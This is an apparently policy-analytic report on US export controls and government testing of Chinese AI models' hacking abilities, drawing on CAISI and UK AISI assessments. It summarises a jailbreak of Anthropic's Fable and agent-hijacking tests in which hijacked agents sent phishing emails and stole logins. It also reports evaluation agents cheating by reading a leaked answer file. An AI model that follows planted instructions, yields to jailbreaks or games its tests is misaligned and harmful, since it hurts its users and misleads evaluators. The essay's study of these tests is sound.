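In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The accusation could lead to export controls, though it does not impose any itself. It concerns how the companies obtained their models' capabilities, so a report showing that a model was harmless would not rebut it.

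Suspicion of distillation does affect the incentive to publish. An unexpectedly strong result on any test raises the question of how a company with fewer chips achieved it, and Americans find distillation a persuasive answer. In its 2025 report, the Select Committee cited the similarity between R1's reasoning and that of OpenAI's models as evidence of distillation. But strong coding scores raise the same suspicion, and Chinese developers publish those without hesitation.

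### The controls on Anthropic's models

The record so far gives Chinese developers little reason to think that their test results would determine US restrictions. The strongest evidence to the contrary is the case of Anthropic, an American company that had been unusually open about its models' hacking abilities. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on those models.

Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was dangerously good at hacking and had held it back from wide release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block users from its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that there were narrow ways around the safeguards and that someone would probably find a general one eventually. Three days later, it received a letter from Lutnick.

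The letter required a licence for any export of Fable or Mythos, including access for foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at that scale, so it switched off both models for everybody. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

#### The formal ground and the trigger

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. The formal ground was therefore who might use the models, much like the grounds for restricting Z.ai and the H200. He invoked powers over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the department had never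 used in this way. Several export-control lawyers and other specialists doubted that these powers applied, since customers use such models over the internet and the models stay where they are.

The immediate trigger seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It added that no tester had yet found a method that unlocked Fable's hacking skills in general.

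Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, and the government has not published its side in detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, explained part of it to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' guardrails. Kessler said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk of the models spreading and "wasn't based on a phone call". He identified CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments.

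Kessler also explained that this kind of letter, which informs one company of a special licence requirement, does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Adding a company to the Entity List takes a vote among departments. Commerce can therefore move much faster against an American developer than it usually does against a Chinese one.

#### Whether Anthropic's openness invited the controls

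Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who said of the company, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." He compared its publicity to describing its product "as a munition in every press release", and thought a government would eventually believe it.

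American restrictions seem to rest partly on what developers disclose. A jailbreak is alarming only if the abilities it unlocks are alarming, and Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos's were. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, Washington had restricted the developer that gave the loudest warnings and left alone one with a similar model.

But Anthropic differed from other developers in more than its openness. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". Some people saw the June letter as part of this dispute, which would explain it without the company's safety reports. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the letter reflected a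 legal campaign against one company or extreme hawkishness, and neither explanation depends on those reports.

The government also did not need to read Anthropic's publications to know what the models could do. It had helped test Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch, and someone close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. OpenAI's experience suggests that a model's ability mattered more than publicity, because OpenAI faced limits once its model was strong enough, even though it hadn't held a model back as publicly as Anthropic had. Two weeks after the letter, it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). But OpenAI also publishes capability results, so its case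 can't show what would have happened to an equally strong developer that published nothing.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to request the missing evidence, namely the technical evaluations behind the decision (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether the ability that worried the department was unique to one developer or also present in other models, "including open weight models". If the department held every model to the same standard, as that question implies, it would have to test the leading Chinese ones. It would then learn from American testers whether those models had the ability, regardless of what their developers had published.

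#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 trusted companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*). Four days later he withdrew all controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing a new BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

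The episode lasted 18 days. Anthropic's technical staff met officials on almost all of the first few days, and its chief executive and Lutnick were both due at the G7 summit in France. A company that can talk to the government restricting it and show it new safeguards has a way to get the restrictions lifted. Z.ai had been on the Entity List for about a year and a half by then. A Chinese developer can't negotiate with Commerce on such terms, and if it publishes a model's weights, it can't add safeguards to copies already downloaded.

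The June letter was meant to keep American models away from Chinese and Russian spies. Washington can't use export controls to keep a Chinese model from Chinese spies, so its tools against a Chinese developer are to cut off its chips, its money or its American customers. Officials could decide to do this because a model was good at hacking. The Anthropic case shows that they will act on such a fear within days, but not that they would learn of the danger from the developer's report or act because of it.

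Anthropic's case is most useful as evidence of what a Chinese company might have come to fear in the summer of 2026. It can't explain Chinese developers' silence in 2025, because it happened a year later.

### Evidence that persuades without being cited

Official reasons for restrictions are rarely complete. The Federal Register's sentence about Z.ai covers ten companies, and the interagency committee's discussions are confidential, so a test result could have influenced a vote without appearing in the public notice. Outsiders can learn more about such influence from politicians' letters urging restrictions, because a politician trying to persuade has no reason to leave out a good argument.

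Moolenaar wrote one of these to Lutnick on 28 January 2026, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published. He wanted Commerce to enforce the H200 rule so strictly that it might stop sales to China altogether. His arguments were as follows:

- Chinese military procurement records, which the Jamestown Foundation had studied, showed the armed forces adopting DeepSeek's models.
- CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, had downloaded R1 and found it up to 50% likelier to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on topics that Beijing considers sensitive.
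- Nvidia's documents showed that its engineers had helped DeepSeek to train more efficiently, and that V3 had needed only 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips.

The last figure was DeepSeek's own, from its technical report on V3. Moolenaar read it as proof that DeepSeek had got almost frontier-level performance out of second-rate chips and so undermined the controls. This is the clearest case in the record of an American politician using a Chinese developer's boast to argue for restricting its supplies, even though he took the number from Nvidia's files. The figure concerned efficiency, which DeepSeek had publicized because it impresses customers and engineers.

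CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's model writes insecure code looks more like a safety result, but it is not about a dangerous capability either, because the flaw puts the model's own users at risk rather than the other people a model good at hacking would endanger. Moolenaar used the finding to ask Commerce for a rule on the use of Chinese models in the United States, separate from the chip controls. DeepSeek could not have prevented this by staying silent, since CrowdStrike ran the model on its own computer.

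If Chinese developers had published hacking scores, Moolenaar would very probably have used them too. His letter drew on military records, an outside test and a training statistic, and a developer's admission that its model could break into networks would have helped his case more than any of these. To that extent, the fear behind the hypothesis is reasonable. A House report of November 2026 is a fairer test of how politicians use such admissions, because it came out after Z.ai's and Moonshot's disclosures.

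But arguments of this kind did not often succeed in 2025 and early 2026. The committee wanted controls on the H20, but the administration resumed sales within months of imposing them. Moolenaar objected, but the administration moved on to the H200. The departments approved a listing for DeepSeek, but the administration shelved it along with more than 100 others. Each time, the administration had a detailed dossier against Chinese companies but gave priority to other interests, including its relations with Beijing.

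A change in those interests could reverse this quickly. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had the tools to limit the spread of their models. He was talking about American developers, but the listings of Chinese developers had also been approved and were ready to use. An administration that wanted a reason to publish those listings might prefer a Chinese company's own hacking results to confidential intelligence, because it could quote the results in public.

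This gives DeepSeek in particular a motive to avoid alarming announcements while its listing is pending. No DeepSeek executive has said that the listing influenced what the company publishes, and this motive would not explain the company's silence before the committee took up its case.

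## What silence hides when the US government tests the models itself

US officials restricted Chinese companies without waiting for the companies' own test results. Silence could still protect a developer if it kept officials from learning what the developer's models can do. Since September 2025 CAISI has tested Chinese models itself and published the scores, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directs. By the end of July 2026 it had published five assessments, covering models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It could do most of this work with weights that anyone can download.

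### DeepSeek as a laggard

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally rather than using the developers' own services. DeepSeek therefore took no part in the test and could not have stopped it.

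Two of the benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, measured hacking. Cybench is the set of exercises that CNAS later relied on, and in CVE-Bench a model attacks known flaws in web applications. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, and CAISI listed them again in December, when it added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
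| OpenAI gpt-oss (open-weight) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

DeepSeek's best model trailed GPT-5 by about 33 points on Cybench. It also trailed gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, on both tests, so in September 2025 a hacker who wanted a model to download would have done better with gpt-oss than with any DeepSeek model.

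CAISI gave security more prominence. It tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in an email, website or file that an AI agent will read. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

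R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. To measure censorship, CAISI tested the models on what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes as a dataset of politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

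Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the findings to promote American products. He said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI added that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Calling a model lagging and insecure is different from calling it dangerously capable. Hijacking, like the insecure code that CrowdStrike found, puts the model's own users at risk. The jailbreaking result is closer to evidence of a dangerous capability, but a model that answers nearly every malicious request can help a criminal only as far as its abilities allow, and CAISI had just measured DeepSeek's hacking ability as well below GPT-5's.

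In September 2025 the Commerce Department chose to say that DeepSeek was behind, but the same figures would have supported a more alarming account. DeepSeek's Cybench score had more than doubled between R1 and V3.1, its safeguards barely worked, and anyone could download the weights. CNAS made a similar argument about Chinese models in June 2026, partly from CAISI's numbers. If DeepSeek had published its own mediocre hacking scores in the summer of 2025, Lutnick could have quoted them to show that it was behind. That would have hurt DeepSeek's reputation with customers, but nothing in his statement threatened its access to chips.

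CAISI's findings sometimes favored the Chinese developer. In 2025 CAISI found that GPT-5-mini did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The V4 evaluation also shows how little officials trust a developer's own numbers. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks CAISI had committed to in advance, some of which were not public, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months older. DeepSeek had published no hacking score, but CAISI estimated from a sample that V4 Pro would solve 32% of CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

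### GLM-5.2 and the developer's empty entries

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July and posted it on 17 July with a summary of the main findings (CAISI, 2026). CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in hacking. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

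The main hacking test was ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, built around 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 41 already have a fix. The tester gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and the model has up to 300 turns to build an attack. An automatic grader awards up to 16 flags for each flaw, in five tiers:

1. Running the faulty code (two flags).
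2. Triggering the bug, for instance by crashing the program (three flags).
3. Gaining control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that contains attacks (four flags).
4. Reading and writing memory beyond the sandbox (five flags).
5. Taking over the program and running the attacker's own code (two flags).

CAISI scored each model by the share of available flags it captured. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%, or about three and a half flags per flaw, so on an average flaw it ran the faulty code and got partway to triggering the bug. Claude Mythos Preview captured 57.2%, or about nine flags per flaw, while GPT-5.5 captured 40.7% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 captured 38.1%. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 70.5%, followed by Mythos Preview at 65.6%, Opus 4.8 at 48.4% and GLM-5.2 at 39.3%.

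GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

For each subject, CAISI listed its own findings beside an entry headed "Developer's Self-Reported Results". Under overall capabilities, it quoted Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, then objected that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had built. The cyber entry reads, "The developer did not self-report results for cyber capabilities benchmarks." The entries for agent security and safeguards are similar.

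CAISI officially noted that Z.ai had not published scores for the model's hacking ability, and gave its own scores on the next page. If Z.ai had hoped to hide that ability from the Commerce Department, it failed within about three weeks of the release.

The empty cyber entry is also hard to explain. Z.ai had published a CyberGym score for GLM-5, so it knew how to run such a test and had been willing to report the result. At the time, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world at hacking, so a weak score is an unlikely reason for the omission. Z.ai may have marketed GLM-5.2 as a coding model and left out everything else. It may also have feared US government scrutiny, but it was already on the Entity List, and it announced much stronger hacking results for GLM-5.3 only eight weeks later.

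### Kimi K3 and a simulated company network

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, joined CAISI to examine the model before that date. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it in August.

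K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the top flag, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20.

The institutes also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

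The institutes concluded from that one success that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. CNAS had predicted in June that Chinese models would soon be able to act without human guidance, and the government now had a published example. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also has no defenders, sets off no alarms, and contains a path its designers meant attackers to find.

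K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. By the definition used here, K3 had a dangerous capability, and the US government said so before Moonshot released the weights. Even so, CAISI's main message, as with DeepSeek, was that the model performed "significantly below" the best American models.

Moonshot was accused of distilling K3 from an Anthropic model even though it was behind. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named the model as Fable and also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under US export controls. The Decoder argued that K3's low hacking scores fit the distillation charge. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have had few good examples of advanced hacking to learn from.

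The argument is clever but weak, since a model can fail at the hardest step simply because that step is hard. In May, Lee and Brumley had run ExploitBench on eight publicly available models, five of them American. Only GPT-5.5 achieved code execution, on a single flaw and only with the help of OpenAI's own coding tool. Still, Moonshot's experience is discouraging for a developer that hopes a modest hacking score will reassure Americans, because The Decoder took one as evidence of copying.

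### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment and at 24.4% in the joint assessment published six days later. The institutes gave no reason for the change, so any explanation is a guess based on what is known about how they ran the test.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 3-point difference between the two scores. CAISI gave the first score a margin of 0.9 points, apparently a standard error. If the second score had the same margin, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points (0.9 × √2), less than half the actual difference.

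A change in the set-up is more likely. CAISI had rebuilt ExploitBench on different software, Inspect, and turned on a feature called AutoNudge. Judging by its name, AutoNudge prompts a model to keep going, as the coaching in the original benchmark does. CAISI also ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2's weights, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. The joint team may have changed any of these.

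Lee and Brumley showed how much such choices matter by coaching the models in mid-task. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, triggered the bug in 16 cases, up from 13.

A model's score also depends on how testers combine repeated attempts. Suppose a model captures 3, 3 and 5 of the 16 flags in three attempts at the same flaw. Its average is 23%, but counting every flag it captured in any attempt would give it at least 31%. Lee and Brumley use this more generous rule for their main results, while the public leaderboard uses the average, as Epoch AI explains.

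The difference does not affect either conclusion about GLM-5.2, which was far behind the American leaders on both scores, but it does affect comparisons between Chinese models. K3 leads GLM-5.2 by about 8 points if both scores come from the joint test, and by about 11 if GLM-5.2's older score is used. Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran ExploitBench on that later model through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model's score of 54.4%, which the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen relayed in August, does not mean that GLM-5.3 was two and a half times as good as the GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested.

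### How long silence protects a hacking result

The government has become faster at publishing:

| Model | Release | US government's first published test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About eight months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

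The week for K3 is still longer than the 72 hours CNAS wanted, and the institutes managed it only by testing little besides hacking. But the delay is shrinking, which leaves less time in which a silent developer knows something that Washington doesn't.

Private testers are sometimes quicker. By 25 June, nine days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep had published evaluations of it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In Graphistry's test, it solved 28 of 59 hacking challenges, more than any other open-weight model, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Irregular, which later tested GLM-5.3, ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and credited it with strong skills in reverse engineering and building custom attacks in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security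 Benchmarks*.

Such tests can also be cheap. Lee and Brumley paid an average of $6.49 for each attempt by GLM-5.1, which they used through Z.ai's ordinary paid service. The main experiment made three attempts at each of 41 flaws, so it cost about $800 for GLM-5.1. It cost about $670 for Kimi K2.6 and $95 for MiniMax M2.7. These sums exclude the researchers' time and the considerable work of building the benchmark, but other testers can now download it for free.

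Even without testing a model, officials can make a fair guess at what it can do. In July 2026 UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

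Adding the estimated 4 to 7 months to Mythos Preview's April release gives a date between August and November for an open-weight Chinese model of similar ability, and GLM-5.3 came in August. UK AISI had warned against using the estimate this way, because it could not tell whether open models would make the same sudden jump as Mythos Preview. The guess worked in one case, which isn't enough to rely on, but it suggests that GLM-5.3's hacking scores should not have greatly surprised anyone in Washington who had read UK AISI's work.

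Outside testing changes the developer's calculation. Let q be the chance that outsiders will find and publish the same capability whatever the developer does, and let Δp now be the rise in the chance of restriction if Washington learns of the capability at all. Silence prevents only the part of the harm that outsiders would not have caused anyway, so a developer should publish if

B > (1 − q) × Δp × L

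In the earlier example, publishing had an expected cost of $20 million. That cost falls to $2 million if outsiders have a 90% chance of finding the capability, but only to $16 million if they have a 20% chance.

This argument may be wrong to assume that an outsider's finding and a developer's admission are equally damaging. Politicians can quote an admission without defending the test behind it, and CAISI often describes Chinese models as lagging, which may make its results seem less alarming. But officials have good reason to trust CAISI's numbers more than a developer's. These effects may roughly cancel out, though nobody has measured them.

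For hacking by open-weight models, q was probably close to 1 by the summer of 2026. By then, a developer that stayed silent about hacking to avoid export controls gained only a few weeks' secrecy and gave up any benefit of publishing. Silence made more sense in early 2025, before CAISI had published a test of any Chinese model, so DeepSeek's silence about R1 is easier to reconcile with the hypothesis than Z.ai's about GLM-5.2. But q is much lower for other dangerous capabilities.

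### What outside testers can't see

#### Biology

CAISI's published work on biology tests whether models refuse to answer, not whether their answers are accurate, so a model that gave long, confident and wrong instructions would score as badly as one that gave correct ones. CAISI's science benchmarks are general exams such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions on which GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. They show that GLM-5.2 knows a good deal of science, but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

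Researchers outside government have gone a little further by measuring what Chinese models know about dangerous biology. Some ran R1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Concordia AI used its monitoring platform. It is harder to measure uplift, the amount by which a model improves a person's chance of completing the dangerous work. That requires volunteers, laboratory tasks and a comparison group without the model. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published an uplift study of a Chinese model.

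According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI has evaluated leading models since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety. But its comparison of open and closed models, like the joint test of K3, covered only hacking, and UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. The US government may also have unpublished results, since CAISI builds some of its tests with other federal agencies. Chinese developers can't know whether such results exist, so they can't be sure that staying silent about biology hides anything from the US government.

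#### Autonomy

The simulated network shows how far a model can carry out an attack by itself, which is one kind of harmful autonomy. CAISI's software tests, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, resemble some of an AI researcher's work. CAISI's published assessments don't cover whether a Chinese model could do AI research unaided, copy itself to other machines or resist being switched off. The most detailed public evidence on shutdown comes from the assessment that DeepSeek chose to commission from Concordia AI in November 2026.

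#### Closed and unreleased models

CAISI can't run a closed-weight model on its own servers. It would have to send its questions to the developer's service, where the developer could see them, recognise the tester, add filters or close the account. Sending secret questions about biological weapons to a server in Beijing would be foolish. CAISI and UK AISI tested K3 before its weights were public, but even that test was narrower than usual because of how the model was hosted.

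Silence therefore hides more at a company like Baidu than at DeepSeek. If the hypothesis is right, developers of closed models should be the quietest. But they also have other reasons to be quiet, including the draft Chinese export rules.

CAISI cannot test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company gives it access. American developers let the government test some models before release, but no Chinese developer is publicly known to do so. If a Chinese developer had a far stronger unreleased model, CAISI would learn of it only from the company or from spies.

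#### Scores that are too low or too high

Outsiders may also underestimate the models they can test. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although an attacker could remove them. UK AISI said it had probably slightly understated the abilities of open-weight models because it had not adapted its methods to each one. The developer knows how it trained the model and can spend months finding the best way to use it.

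Other errors push scores up. In an article on cheating in agent evaluations, CAISI said its agents found the solution to a Cybench exercise in a configuration file where someone had left it by mistake. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A developer that published its own results and methods would help officials correct errors in both directions, but it would also have to admit any result worse than CAISI's.

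#### The weeks before release

A developer can test a model for weeks before anyone outside has heard of it. During that time, only the developer can decide to delay the launch, strengthen the safeguards or keep the weights private. If CAISI issues a warning after the weights have been released, it reaches attackers at the same time as defenders.

Moonshot promised to release K3's weights eleven days after launching the model. Within the first seven days, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network by itself, and that its safeguards did not prevent this. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had said it would repeat its full set of hacking tests on K3 once it could download the model, but by late October its blog listed no such follow-up.

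## How the companies and Beijing answered

American officials have accused Chinese developers of spying, theft, smuggling and making insecure models. A developer with reassuring test results could publish them in reply, while one that feared how American readers would react would do better to keep quiet. DeepSeek rarely replied to anyone. Z.ai, Alibaba and Baidu rejected the US government's labels, and Chinese officials complained about American motives.

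### Who asked DeepSeek about the House report

At least three outlets sought a response from DeepSeek after the Select Committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025. Neither the company nor the Chinese embassy responded immediately, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) could not reach a DeepSeek spokesman. Both stories appeared the day after the report, so the company may have had only hours to reply. DeepSeek had still not responded two weeks later, when Tech Policy Press published Huot-Marchand's *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (2025).

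Nvidia did answer, saying that its products in the Singapore case went on to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, but not to China. The statement that Huot-Marchand quoted also mentioned Nvidia's contribution to American jobs and tax revenue. The Washington Times had received no immediate response from Nvidia either, although the company had given other reporters a statement. One newspaper's failure to get a comment is therefore weak evidence that a company refused to give one. DeepSeek's silence over two weeks is somewhat stronger evidence of a refusal.

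We can learn little about dangerous capabilities from DeepSeek's silence. The committee had accused the company of sending user data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. Biology or hacking test results would not have rebutted any of these accusations. A denial about chips or copying would have been more relevant, but investigators could have checked it, and a company that might soon face sanctions has an ordinary legal reason to avoid making statements they can check.

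### Companies that did reply

When the Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, the company promptly said that it strongly opposed the decision, that the decision had no factual basis, and that its business would not suffer materially because it controlled the core technology behind its models. If the listing did not materially hurt its business, Z.ai had less reason than DeepSeek to hide a dangerous result. But Z.ai needed to reassure its customers and investors, so it would probably have played down any damage.

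In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to a different list, its register of "Chinese military companies", which grew from 134 entities to 188. Both companies strongly rejected the description, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). Legal experts told the South China Morning Post that being listed damages a company's reputation and could lead to limits on American investment. Alibaba's shares fell 1.43% in Hong Kong the next day, while Baidu's rose 0.52%.

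Safety testing would not have helped Alibaba or Baidu, because the Pentagon accused them of links to the Chinese military. A published hacking score might even have hurt them, since an army would want a model that is good at hacking. Both companies also have public shareholders who expect a response to such news, whereas DeepSeek has no publicly traded shares. That may explain why they spoke up and DeepSeek didn't, even if all three feared export controls equally.

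### What the Chinese government said

Chinese officials spoke for the country rather than for any one developer. On 9 June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian objected to the Pentagon's list, accusing the United States of stretching the idea of national security and drawing up discriminatory lists. The Commerce Ministry called on Washington to reverse the measures immediately. A week later, after Reuters reported that the Trump administration had held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, Lin urged the United States to stop politicising and weaponising trade and technology. The state-run Global Times reported all three responses in *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), and none of them cites a safety test.

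The ministry had made a similar complaint in 2025. *US House Committee brands China's DeepSeek 'profound threat'* (The Week, 2025) reports that China accused India and other countries of politicising trade and technology when they barred officials from using DeepSeek for fear of data leaks. China was responding to those earlier bans, not to the House report, although the two stories ran together. The embassy did not respond on the day of the report, but that doesn't mean Beijing had no view of it.

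Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told the state-run Global Times that export controls had done little to slow China and tended to speed up its search for homegrown technology. Gao Lingyun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the same paper that controls raise companies' costs and disrupt supply chains. For a developer deciding whether to publish, Hu's comment implies that a restriction would do less harm as Chinese chips improve, while Gao's implies that it would still do some.

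If officials believe American security concerns are a pretext, they have no reason to respond with test results. A company whose government has taken that position publicly may also hesitate to publish a detailed reply, because doing so would treat the concerns as sincere.

### September 2025

CAISI's evaluation of 30 September 2025 gave DeepSeek a better opportunity to respond on safety, because it criticised how the company's models behaved in tests. DeepSeek could have disputed the method or published its own figures. TechRepublic's article of 2 October quoted Lutnick's warning about relying on foreign AI but included no comment from DeepSeek or Beijing, though it doesn't mention asking for one.

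The same article described DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of DeepSeek's model that Huawei had produced with Zhejiang University. Huawei said it blocked nearly all common threats and resisted jailbreaks better. Huawei announced the model separately, not in reply to CAISI. But the announcement shows that a Chinese company could advertise safety results that autumn, at least if they were good and concerned what a model refuses. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, so it had less to lose than DeepSeek from American attention.

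#### What DeepSeek's *Nature* paper tested

DeepSeek had published its own safety results 13 days before CAISI's evaluation, in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* released on 17 September. The researchers compared R1 with other leading models on public sets of harmful or sensitive questions and on a set of their own. They also tested it in many languages and against jailbreaks. They rated R1's safety without filters as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that the filters on DeepSeek's service made it much safer.

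These tests measured whether R1 gave harmful or biased answers, not how much it could help someone grow a pathogen, how far it could get in a computer network, or whether it could do AI research unaided. DeepSeek came closest to discussing dangerous capabilities when it warned that a jailbroken R1 might give workable recipes for explosives, and that anyone who downloads the model could train its protections away. The warning was frank for a company that supposedly fears American scrutiny, though it included no capability score.

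Peer review of the paper also produced an answer that reporters had not been able to get. Referees asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, and the researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which probably contained text written by AI. DeepSeek wanted the paper published and *Nature* could refuse, which gave the journal leverage that CAISI and the press lacked.

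#### Transparency in principle

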